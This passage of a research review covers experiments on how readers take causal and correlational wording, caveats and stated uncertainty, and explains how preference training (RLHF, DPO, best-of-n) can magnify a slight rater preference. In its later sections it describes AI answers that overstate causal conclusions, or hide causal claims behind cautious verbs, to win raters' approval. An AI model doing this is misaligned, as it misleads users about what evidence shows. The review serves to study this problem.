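The researchers' statistical model can be used to compare the influence of a pair's plausibility with that of the line's steepness. For a fairly plausible pair, which the first group had rated 3.66 on average, the model predicts a rating of about 3.0 even if the line on the chart is flat. For a less plausible pair, which the first group had rated 2.01, it predicts about 2.0 with a flat line, and 3.0 only when the line is nearly two-thirds as steep as the steepest one in the study. These predictions are averages, and the model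 explains only 17% of the variation in individual ratings.

Such ratings are not necessarily mistakes. Participants rated how much one thing causes another, not what the chart showed, and someone who knows that alcohol damages the liver should not abandon that belief because one chart shows a flat line.

Hill and colleagues came closer to asking about the evidence alone, because their questions began "Based on these findings". They surveyed 661 students in January 2022 and 473 that May, and found that topic mattered more than wording.

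The two surveys allowed 12 comparisons between topics, and in half of them the difference was at least as large as the largest wording effect. Replacing "caused" with "was associated with" may therefore change readers' confidence much less than choosing a different study to report.

In the January survey, students were least confident about a finding that children in an after-school reading programme had lower reading scores than other children. Most people would guess that weak readers are more likely to join such a programme, so they can explain the correlation without supposing the programme did any harm. What students already knew probably protected them from a causal error here.

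This is an interpretation, because Hill and colleagues asked how much students knew and cared about each topic, not how plausible they found each causal claim. The topics were not assigned at random, but every student in a survey rated the same four, so differences between students cannot explain the gaps between topics. The gaps were smaller in May, at the end of the statistics course, but that survey used new topics, so the course may not be the reason.

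### Acting on a study despite its flaws

Readers may recognise that a study is weak and still follow its advice. Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021) wrote fictional news articles describing flawed studies of ways to improve learning for *When and why do people act on flawed science?* In one study, students took a maths exam in a tidy or untidy room, but half had come from a maths class and half from an English class. In another, language students chose whether to exercise while they learned.

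Participants rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 5. They also imagined that they were teachers and rated how likely they would be to use the method. The first experiment had 87 undergraduates, and the second had 110 people recruited online. The second experiment also added articles about virtual reality and napping at school. Its participants had already rated tidy classrooms and virtual reality as more effective and practical than exercise and naps.

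| | Strength of the evidence | Likelihood of using the method |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: tidy classroom | 2.60 | 3.87 |
| First experiment: exercise | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Second experiment: more plausible methods | 3.56 | 4.09 |
| Second experiment: less plausible methods | 3.21 | 2.79 |

In the first experiment, participants preferred the method whose evidence they rated as weaker. About half of them pointed out that the groups in the tidy classroom study differed, but many still wanted a tidy classroom. In the second experiment, participants were again much more willing to use the plausible methods. The difference in willingness was 1.30 points, while the difference in their ratings of the evidence was only 0.35 points.

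Tidying a classroom takes little effort, so a teacher could sensibly do it on weak evidence, and this result does not mean that participants mistook a bad study for proof of a cause. The evidence rating is closer to a causal judgement, because participants rated how well the study supported claims such as that exercise "aids" language learning. The more plausible method got a lower evidence rating in the first experiment and a higher one in the second. Michal and colleagues suggest that the flaws in the tidy classroom study may have been more obvious to the undergraduates, but the researchers could not fully explain the reversal.

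Three of the four studies in the second experiment had not assigned people to groups at random. Only 5% of participants mentioned this about the exercise study, 3% about the napping study and 11% about the virtual reality study. For the exercise and virtual reality studies, more participants complained about the sample size than about the lack of random assignment, although a larger sample would not have removed the confounding.

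### Whether a personal story adds anything

The first experiment by Michal and colleagues also tested anecdotes. Each participant read one article without a story and one that opened with a personal story, such as one about a boy whose messy desk made it hard to do his homework. Michal and colleagues expected the story to make the evidence look stronger, as it had in earlier research. The average evidence rating was 2.99 with a story and 2.79 without one, and willingness to use the method was almost identical (3.62 and 3.60). None of the differences was statistically significant.

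With so few participants, this is weak evidence that stories have no effect. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.55 for the difference in evidence ratings. That range includes half a point, which would be a substantial difference on a five-point scale. Michal and colleagues note that participants in the earlier experiment rated eight articles instead of two, and that each read only articles with anecdotes or only articles without them.

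The title of *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (2024) gives a different result for medicine. In three of its experiments, people read about an invented clinical trial, and some also read stories from its supposed patients that repeated what the statistics already covered. Because the statistics came from a trial, these experiments test how people weigh different kinds of evidence, not whether they mistake a correlation for a cause. The case that anecdotes strengthen causal readings of correlations is weaker than the case for explanations or prior beliefs.

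### The same numbers as a graph

In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6 and presented them as a bar graph, a line graph, a scatter plot (one dot per pair) or a short text. They used the same data for four topics, changing only the labels. In one topic, students who ate breakfast more often had higher grades. The bar graph divided students into two groups by how often they ate breakfast and showed each group's average grade. The text gave the same two averages.

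Each of 136 participants saw all four formats, with a different topic for each. They wrote down what they concluded, then rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with a correlational statement and a causal one, such as "If students were to eat breakfast more often, they would have higher GPA."

| Format | Agreement with the causal statement | Wrote a causal conclusion | Wrote a correlational conclusion |
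|---|---|---|---|
| Two bars | 77 | 34% | 53% |
| Text | 71 | 39% | 50% |
| Line graph | 68 | 18% | 76% |
| Scatter plot | 67 | 21% | 69% |

Xiong and colleagues found that the format made a difference, but the plausibility of the causal claim mattered much more. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation a factor accounts for once the effects of the other factors are set aside, was 0.026 for format and 0.274 for plausibility.

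The tenfold gap depends on which topics the researchers chose. They deliberately picked topics that ranged in plausibility, from a link between smoking and cancer to one between Internet Explorer use and homicide. If they had picked four equally plausible topics, the choice of topic would have seemed unimportant.

Still, topics had larger effects than presentation both here and in the study by Hill and colleagues. Each study measured both effects on its own 100-point scale, so they can be compared within each study. The 15-point effect of the explanation about carcinogens can't be ranked with them because it is a difference in the share of students who chose an answer, not in how confident they were.

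Participants' written answers show how plausibility affected their reasoning. One noted the pattern in the Internet Explorer data, then cited "correlation is not causation" and added, "I don't think the two variables are really related in any meaningful way." Others denied there was any correlation, apparently because they did not believe the causal story. Another proposed a mechanism in which Internet Explorer makes people angry and anger leads to homicide. Readers may know the rule about correlation but use it mainly against claims they already doubt. If so, they would be least likely to apply it to plausible claims, where they need it most.

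Xiong and colleagues suspected that the two bars seemed causal because they divided people into groups, as an experiment does. Two participants mentioned "experiments" after seeing bar graphs, although the researchers had told them that the data came from a survey. In a second experiment, 129 people saw data with meaningless labels, averaged within 2, 8 or 16 groups and drawn as bars, lines or dots. Causal ratings averaged 85 for two groups, 83 for eight and 64 for sixteen. Bars had slightly lower ratings overall than lines or dots, so the shape of a bar probably doesn't make people think of causes.

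The pattern did not hold among bar graphs, however, where those with eight bars scored higher than those with two (89 and 73). Averaging also hides the individuals who don't fit the trend, which makes a relationship look stronger. Participants' ratings of the correlation fell in much the same way as their causal ratings (92, 92 and 70), so they may have inferred a cause more readily because the correlation looked stronger. That does not explain the first experiment, where the format had almost no effect on how strongly people agreed that there was a correlation.

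Newer results on chart types fit these findings only loosely. Wang, Borland and colleagues found that a stronger association raised causal ratings more in bar and line charts than in scatter plots, but they used each type of chart for different topics, so the topics could explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues thought it was too early to recommend particular designs. Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024) point out in *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* that people inferred causes from every type of chart, so avoiding some types would not solve the problem.

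### Cautious verbs with a confident mechanism

An AI answer can use a cautious verb and still explain the finding as if it were causal, as in this invented example: "Coffee may be linked to the illness. Caffeine keeps the body under stress, which weakens its defences." The first sentence is suitably cautious for an observational study, but the second describes how coffee would cause the illness and contains no hedge. A check that looked only at the verb in the main claim would miss the causal explanation. If raters respond to explanations as the students in the online course did, many will take the whole answer as causal. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used AI answers or asked raters to compare them.

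A mechanism can be good evidence for a causal claim when there is independent evidence for the mechanism. For example, cigarette smoke contains benzene, a known carcinogen, which is a reason to take the correlation between smoking and cancer more seriously. But a mechanism is weak evidence if the writer could have found an equally convincing one for a false claim.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 38% chance that coffee causes the illness. If a writer could offer a plausible mechanism for 90% of real causes and 80% of spurious ones, reading a plausible mechanism should raise the reader's estimate only to 41%. If the writer could offer one for 90% of real causes but only 20% of spurious ones, the estimate should rise to 73%. A language model that can write a fluent explanation for almost any correlation is probably closer to the first case, unless it also gives evidence that the mechanism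 is real.

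## What hedges and caveats do to understanding, interest and trust

Cautious wording can change what readers conclude, how interested they are, and how much they trust the person who made the claim. A press officer may leave out a caveat for fear that readers won't understand it, that it will bore them, or that it will make the scientists look unsure. Each of these fears needs to be tested separately.

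Misunderstanding a claim is also different from preferring it. A reader who misreads "coffee is associated with the illness" as "coffee causes the illness" may like the two sentences equally well because they seem to mean the same thing. Another reader may see that "causes" goes beyond the evidence and still prefer it because it is short and clear. If all raters were like the first reader, training on their choices would not push a language model towards either wording, but if they were like the second, it would push the model towards overstatement. Most of the experiments described so far measured understanding.

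### What readers take from a caveat

Caveats are rare in health news. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) report that only 62 (14%) of the 428 press releases that UK universities and leading journals issued in 2011 had a suitable caveat against inferring a cause. The researchers suspected that writers expect caveats to confuse or bore readers, and ran four sets of experiments to test whether caveats have that effect.

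In the first set, each participant read nine short news stories based on real press releases. Three stories had no caveat, three ended with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising their results, and three also gave a specific reason for that caveat. In a story about testosterone and empathy, for example, the reason was that the empathy test had been quite simple. Separate groups of 81 to 99 people each answered one question about every story, on a scale from 0 to 100.

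| Question | Change with a general caveat | Change with a specific caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How confident are the researchers? | −13.6 | −18.9 |
| How cautious were the researchers? | +13.0 | +17.4 |
| How interesting is the story? | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| How easy is it to understand? | −1.5 | −1.9 |

Readers clearly noticed the caveats, and caveats that gave a specific reason made the researchers seem more cautious than a general call for more research did. There was no clear evidence that the effect depended on education. The changes in interest and ease were not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for interest extends about four points either way, so caveats may have reduced interest slightly, but by far less than they changed readers' impression of the researchers.

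However, these questions were about the researchers, not about what participants themselves believed. A reader could rate the scientists as cautious and still conclude that testosterone reduces empathy. Most of the caveats also had little to do with causation. Bott and colleagues acknowledge that the caveats addressed it only indirectly, for example by questioning how widely a result applied.

Research on corrections gives a reason to separate judgements of confidence and caution from judgements about causes. In a typical experiment, people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire and then learn that the closet was empty. Many still mention the cylinders when asked what caused the fire. Bott and colleagues had thought caveats might fail in the same way, and they suggest their result differed partly because they asked about confidence and caution instead of causes. They also asked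 immediately after each story, so their result doesn't rule out that readers later forget a caveat but remember the main claim.

Experiments that measured readers' own conclusions found smaller or less certain effects. Neither the note about study design in Isch and colleagues' experiment nor the explicit denial of a cause in the space farming task had a consistent effect.

Readers may also react more to a statement being called a caveat than to what it says. In a second set of experiments, Bott and colleagues wrote caveats that made no sense as limitations. One "caveat" to the testosterone finding was that the hormone had also increased activity in a part of the brain involved in recognising faces. This lowered how confident readers thought the researchers were by about 6 points. The same information had no such effect when it began with a phrase such as "In an exciting development".

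Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. That is reasonable if the only aim is to signal caution, but readers who don't understand a limitation can't tell which conclusion it affects. They may become slightly more doubtful about everything in the story, including the parts with good evidence. An AI answer that ends with a stock sentence about the need for more research might also seem careful without telling readers that smoking could explain the result. This is an inference, since the participants read news stories rather than AI answers.

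### Whether caution costs interest

Bott and colleagues found that removing the original caveats from press releases changed readers' interest by only 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. To check that the scale could detect a loss of interest, they had chosen two of these releases because they expected young adults to enjoy them and two because they expected them to be dull. The enjoyable ones scored 10 points higher, so participants did use the scale to express their preferences.

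In the last experiment, 29 trainee journalists in a mock newsroom had 40 minutes to decide which press releases deserved an article. Neither caveats nor strong causal claims detectably affected their choices. The caveats in this experiment did address causation. Each explained that the study was correlational, that such studies cannot provide evidence of cause and effect, and what kind of study could.

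The students also gave reasons for their decisions. For press releases with a caveat, they cited the caveat or the need for further research 17 times, always as a reason for rejection, and other matters such as novelty or audience size 306 times. Caveats therefore seem to put editors off occasionally, but much less often than dull topics do. This fits the press release trial, in which Adams and colleagues found no sign that more careful releases received less coverage.

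Only this experiment's caveats plainly denied a causal conclusion, but Bott and colleagues did not ask the students how they understood those caveats. The large effects on perceived caution come from milder caveats about other limitations.

None of the participants compared a story with a caveat to the same story without one. Raters in preference training usually compare two answers to the same request, so they can see what a caveat adds and how much longer it makes the answer. They might reward the extra information or find it tiresome, and ratings of separate stories cannot show which they would do.

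### Simple headlines and causal headlines

Clicks are a more direct sign of preference than ratings, because readers choose a headline over everything else on the page. News sites often test several headlines for one article by showing each visitor a random one and counting the clicks. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 such tests from *The Washington Post* and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site that specialised in uplifting stories. They scored each headline's simplicity by combining how common its words were, how readable it was, how formal it was, and how many characters it had.

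Simpler headlines attracted more clicks on both sites, but the effects were tiny. Differences in simplicity correlated with differences in clicks at 0.055 for *The Washington Post* and 0.022 for Upworthy, accounting for about 0.3% and 0.05% of the variation. Shulman and colleagues point out that even tiny effects matter to a large publisher. If 70 million monthly visitors each read three stories, a rise in the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring over 200,000 extra readers.

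The preference was much stronger in a survey experiment with 524 people, who each chose one headline from a list of ten. When the target headlines were simple, 69% of participants chose one of them, compared with 44% when the same headlines were complex. Participants were also better at recognising phrases from the simple versions afterwards. A group of mostly current and former journalists showed neither effect. They also did no better than chance at picking the winning headline from pairs that *The Washington Post* had tested, which suggests that writers' beliefs about what readers want are unreliable.

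The Upworthy result is in some doubt. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, using hypotheses and methods published in advance. They found no significant effect of readability, and longer headlines did slightly better. The two teams selected headlines and measured differences in different ways, so their results do not flatly contradict each other, but the effect is less certain if it depends on those choices.

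Even a strong preference for simple writing would not imply a preference for causal claims, because the simplicity index doesn't measure claim strength and a writer can make causal or noncausal claims in plain or difficult language. The table below gives scores for five invented headlines on the Flesch formula, which both teams used to measure readability. The score depends only on sentence length and syllables per word, and a higher score means easier reading.

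| Headline | Type of claim | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee may make people ill | Hedged causal | 83 |
| Coffee makes people ill | Plain causal | 76 |
| Coffee drinkers fall ill more often | Correlational | 74 |
| Coffee consumption is associated with illness | Correlational | 3 |
| Coffee consumption precipitates illness | Plain causal | −30 |

The first three headlines are about equally easy to read, although they make different claims. Adding "may" even raises the score, because the word is short. The fourth headline scores badly because "consumption" and "associated" are long words, not because it describes a correlation.

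In practice, though, a preference for simplicity could still favour causal claims. Careful writers tend to use the academic phrasing of the fourth headline, while those who want to be brief write the second. If readers choose only between these two, they will usually pick the causal headline because it is simpler. When a model is trained on such choices, it is hard to separate the effect of simplicity from that of claim strength. Offering readers the second and third headlines would be a better test, since these differ in claim strength but hardly at all in simplicity.

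Other features can mislead in the same way. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), which also used Upworthy's tests, found that each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3%. Someone may therefore click on "Coffee damages the heart" because "damages" is negative, not because it is causal. A click also shows only that a reader wanted to know more, perhaps because the claim seemed doubtful, whereas a rater can read the whole answer before judging it.

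### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the *BBC News* website with 1,531. They asked about trust in a number separately from trust in its source.

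In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Another also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

| Average rating (higher means more) | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
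|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain without a significant loss of trust. The verbal statement clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers. In the second experiment, it again reduced trust in the number but not in the source. The stated size of the possible error made little difference in either format. People may not have been able to tell whether a range was wide or narrow, which could explain the result for ranges but not why "slightly higher or lower" and "a lot higher or lower" had similar effects.

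A much larger study supports the broad pattern. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, either alone, with a range from 10% to 34%, or with a sentence saying the figure was uncertain. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and did not affect trust in the people behind it. Statements that acknowledged uncertainty without giving a range could reduce both. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, a range also had little effect on trust when the figures were projections.

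It is reasonable for readers to trust an uncertain estimate somewhat less, because it is less reliable than a certain one. It would be more worrying if they trusted people less for being honest about the uncertainty, but the experiments found little of this when communicators gave a range.

A range cannot express the main uncertainty in an observational study. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a number or claim, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. In the invented survey of 2,000 people, coffee drinkers fell ill 1.9 times as often as abstainers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.8. With 20,000 people and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.1. The larger survey would measure the association more precisely, but the association would still be due entirely to smoking, not coffee.

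A writer who reports only the interval may therefore fully disclose the uncertainty in the number without addressing whether the relationship is causal. Readers might take a narrow interval as support for the causal claim, though these experiments did not test that. The writer has to express doubt about the cause in words, and verbal statements of uncertainty lowered trust in these experiments.

But the verbal statements in these experiments gave no reason for the uncertainty, as a useful causal caveat does. A reader who sees "The researchers did not ask about smoking, which could explain the difference" learns what might be wrong and what evidence would help. Earlier studies reviewed by Kerr and colleagues suggest that the effect on trust depends on how uncertainty is expressed. Speakers were trusted less when they explicitly admitted uncertainty, for example by saying "We are not exactly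 sure" how effective a vaccine will be. Hedges such as "may" and "possibly" did not affect credibility, and a warning that an estimate of national income would probably change as new data arrived did not affect trust in its source. A specific caveat about a confounder could therefore plausibly reduce trust only a little, but none of these studies tested this directly.

Bott and colleagues' results do not show how caveats affect trust, because their participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, not how much they deserved to be believed. The two can differ, since some people trust a scientist more for admitting a limitation.

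### When experts prefer the cautious word

Cautious wording can make a study look better to psychologists. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) wrote summaries of two invented observational studies for *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*. One study followed 10,516 children and reported that higher scientific reasoning scores at the start of kindergarten were associated with a greater chance of attending college. In one version of the summary, an increase in scores "causes" a 7-percentage-point rise in the chance of attending, while in the other it "predicted" the same rise. Both versions ended by recommending more and better science teaching in the early years.

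This recommendation makes sense only if the relationship is causal. If children with high scores go to college because of their home life, extra science lessons may do nothing for children with lower scores. The two versions should therefore have given the recommendation equal support.

The 142 participants were mostly psychology lecturers, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Each read one study in its causal version and the other in its predictive version. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the quality of the design and analysis at 3.24 on average with "predicts" and 2.80 with "causes", and support for the recommendation at 2.24 and 2.07 respectively. The difference in quality was robust, but the difference in support was statistically significant only when Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues included everyone, and not among the 55 people who met all the criteria set in advance.

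The lower quality ratings for "causes" may be reasonable. A study can be good enough to predict who will go to college without being good enough to show why, as one participant explained. Others may have objected only to the wording, since psychologists learn not to use causal words for observational studies. The ratings of support are more informative. Participants were sceptical in both conditions, but "predicts" did not make them more sceptical of advice that depended on a cause.

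Many participants may not have seen "predicts" as a cautious word. When Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues asked how many of the two summaries used explicitly causal language, 53 people answered "both", and 55% of participants missed the correct answer, "only one". The question was therefore a poor attention check, but the responses fit what Haber and colleagues found among expert reviewers.

A language model would learn to overstate causes from raters with the opposite preference to these psychologists. Trained raters might similarly reward an answer for writing "predicts", even if it then gave advice that assumed a cause. That would teach the model to avoid causal verbs but not unsupported causal conclusions. Whether lay raters share the psychologists' preference is unknown, because Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues deliberately left lay people out. They reasoned that the public mostly learns about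 research from news media, which often ignore the convention.

### The dispute over associational language

Supporters of the convention argue that associational words let authors report what they observed without claiming more than they know. They also expect the words to stop readers from thinking a cause is established, and to make them more careful about policies that depend on one. The best support comes from Isch and colleagues' experiment, in which fewer readers wrote causal summaries when the wording was associational, although half still did.

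Critics reply that the convention hides what researchers are trying to find out. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues describe the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's argument about wine and heart disease. If researchers wanted to know only whether the two go together, they would have no reason to adjust for confounders. When they do adjust, they are trying to estimate wine's effect on heart disease, whatever verb they use in the conclusion.

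An insurer who wants to predict which customers will fall ill can use the coffee survey's raw rates of 6.8% and 3.6%, whatever the reason coffee drinkers fall ill more often. Someone deciding whether to give up coffee needs to know whether the gap remains among people with the same smoking habits. When a paper reports that coffee "predicts" illness and then advises people to drink less, it bases that advice on a result that is only enough for the insurer's purpose.

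Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes describe researchers who imply an interesting causal claim in their introduction and recommendations, then fall back on the dull but safe statement that two things are correlated when a reviewer objects. They compare this to a motte-and-bailey castle, where people lived in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues share the concern but don't accuse researchers of doing this deliberately. They think it follows naturally from a rule against causal words in a field where most people care about causes.

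Like Feeney and colleagues, the critics recommend that researchers be open about their causal aims and assumptions, which would let reviewers judge a study by the standard its conclusion needs. But Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues also warn that lifting the ban could backfire: if authors could write "causes" and changed nothing else, they would make stronger claims from the same evidence. Their experiment cannot show which outcome is more likely, because it measured how readers rate a finished abstract, not how authors design a study.

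The two sides are partly worried about different readers. Reviewers can examine a list of assumptions, and a vague verb may discourage them from doing so. Newspaper readers rarely see such a list, and a plain "causes" may be all they see of the paper. An author can state a causal question without giving a causal answer, for example by writing: "We wanted to know whether coffee causes the illness. Coffee drinkers fell ill more often, but we did not ask about smoking, which could explain the difference." This makes the aim as clear as the critics want and claims no more than the defenders would allow. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues suggest that journals could require important limitations to appear in titles and abstracts, where press officers and journalists are more likely to see them.

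## How raters' choices train a language model

A rater who prefers a firm AI answer helps train the model, whereas a reader who prefers a firm headline may simply click on it. Even if only a slight majority of raters prefer firm wording, training can make the model use it almost every time.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, a model trained on internet text, in four steps:

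1. Raters wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This produced the starting model.
2. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs. This is a program that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, and fitting adjusts it until the winners tend to score higher than the losers.
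4. The language model answered about 31,000 further requests. The reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In the last step, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The reward model is only reliable for answers like those the raters saw, so a language model that moved too far could get high scores for bad text.

Some developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to adjust the language model directly, making it more likely to write the answers raters chose and less likely to write the ones they rejected. In theory this method has the same optimum as RLHF, so a bias in the raters' choices should have the same effect.

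Others leave the language model unchanged, have it write several drafts and show the user the one with the highest score. Suppose each draft has a 50% chance of using "causes", the drafts are otherwise identical, and "causes" always scores higher. The best of four drafts will then use "causes" 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), however small the difference in score.

An AI judge can also replace the raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, had GPT-4 choose between the answers. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. If an AI judge had learned to favour firm causal claims, it could pass that preference on to models trained on its choices, though this is an inference.

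### Who the raters are and what they see

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that mainly measured how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about nine in ten had a degree and none had a doctorate. More recent projects are often larger and more specialised. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions for their dataset, and required raters to have a relevant degree for questions about science and technology.

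Ordinary users act as raters too. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI trains reward models on these choices.

Raters see the request and the competing answers, but they see the underlying study only if the user included it, for example by pasting in an abstract and asking for a summary. Of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model, 4.2% asked for summaries, 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, and 12.4% were open questions, which come without a text. A rater comparing two answers to "Is coffee bad for me?" would have to look for the research.

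Some projects let raters look things up. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check facts online but banned AI tools. The 29 professional raters who worked on *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, could use any resources they needed. Each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. That is long enough to find an abstract and see whether the study was a randomised trial, but hardly long enough to judge whether the analysis adjusted properly for confounders.

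Instructions also vary in how much they emphasise accuracy:

- Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled training data. For the final evaluation they reversed the order.
- Anthropic's researchers let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).
- For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 raters in five countries had to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences.

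None of these instructions concerns claim strength. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters assess each answer on 12 items, and the one closest to claim strength was whether the answer contained a "hallucination" (made-up information). A rater who thought "causes" was clearer than "is associated with" and only slightly less accurate could reasonably have chosen the answer that used "causes" under the training instructions. The evaluation instructions would have discouraged this choice for medical advice, where raters were supposed to give even a slight loss of truthfulness more weight than a gain in helpfulness.

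These examples come from published research. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that companies keep much of their preference training secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a model behaves as the company intended when it wrote the raters' instructions.

### What a 55% preference does

Suppose two answers are identical except that one says coffee "is associated with" an illness and the other says coffee "causes" it. Raters compare them, and 55% choose the causal answer.

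Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the rewards of two answers, rA and rB, to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the chance, because it depends only on the difference between them. Raters' choices can therefore reveal differences between rewards but not their absolute values, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*.

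Reversing the formula gives the reward gap as the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. For the coffee answers, the odds are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, so the gap is 0.20.

Training then seeks the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution, in which each answer's probability follows this rule:

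trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, with a smaller β letting it move further. Under this rule, training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap / β). For the coffee answers, the gap is 0.20, so with β = 0.1 the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes the causal one 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time.

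| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of causal answers if the start was 50% | Share of causal answers if the start was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

With equal starting odds and β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a smaller β, it exaggerates the split, because training optimizes for a high score rather than for matching the raters' proportions. Raising the causal share from 50% to 88% adds about 0.077 to the average reward and about 0.033 to the penalty, for a net gain of about 0.044. Raising it from 50% to 100% adds 0.100 to the reward and 0.069 to the penalty, for a smaller net gain of about 0.031.

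Developers use small values of β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, while Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), lowering β, which lets the model move further from the starting model, generally improved results on a standard test of answer quality, up to a point. A developer who chooses β for overall quality may therefore also magnify any slight preference for causal wording.

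The same arithmetic can also make a model more cautious. If 45% of raters chose the causal answer, a model that started out equally likely to write either answer would, with β = 0.1, write the causal one only 12% of the time.

### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly. If only 100 raters had compared the coffee answers and 55 had chosen the causal one, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 45% to 65%. With β = 0.1, the trained model's share of causal answers could be anywhere from 12% to over 99%. A real reward model also learns from comparisons on other topics, but few of those pairs will differ only in claim strength.

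It also assumes that the reward model learns from every individual choice. Wang and colleagues instead averaged and rounded the three judgements of each pair that agreed most, and did not train on ties. Suppose three raters compare the coffee answers, and each independently has a 55% chance of calling the causal one "slightly better" and a 45% chance of saying the same of the cautious one. A two-to-one split would round to a tie, so only unanimous verdicts would be used for training. The causal answer would win about 65% of those (0.55³ against 0.45³), and the reward gap would triple to 0.60. With β = 0.1, the trained model would then use the causal wording more than 99% of the time.

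Raters may not have a stable preference for a model to learn. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The researchers left "slightly better" choices out of their tests because these were less consistent. Raters would probably make this kind of choice between two answers about coffee that differ by a few words.

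Purely random choices would do little harm, since they pull the split towards 50% and shrink the gap. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency in two datasets was biased in a particular direction. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. A 55% share could therefore result from some feature of the task, such as how it presented the answers, and training would still magnify it.

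A single reward also doesn't show how much raters disagree. Raters might choose "causes" 55% of the time because each is nearly indifferent between the coffee answers, or because 55% of them always choose it and 45% always reject it. The formula gives the same reward gap in both cases, so the trained model would usually write "causes" even for people who strongly object to it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that training on average preferences can serve some groups badly.

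Finally, a real model can produce many possible answers, and training may stop before it reaches the optimum. At the optimum, the multiplier of 7.4 still applies to the two coffee answers, but the overall share of causal claims also depends on the rewards of all the other answers and on the starting model. If the starting model almost never wrote "causes", the share might stay low even with a large multiplier.

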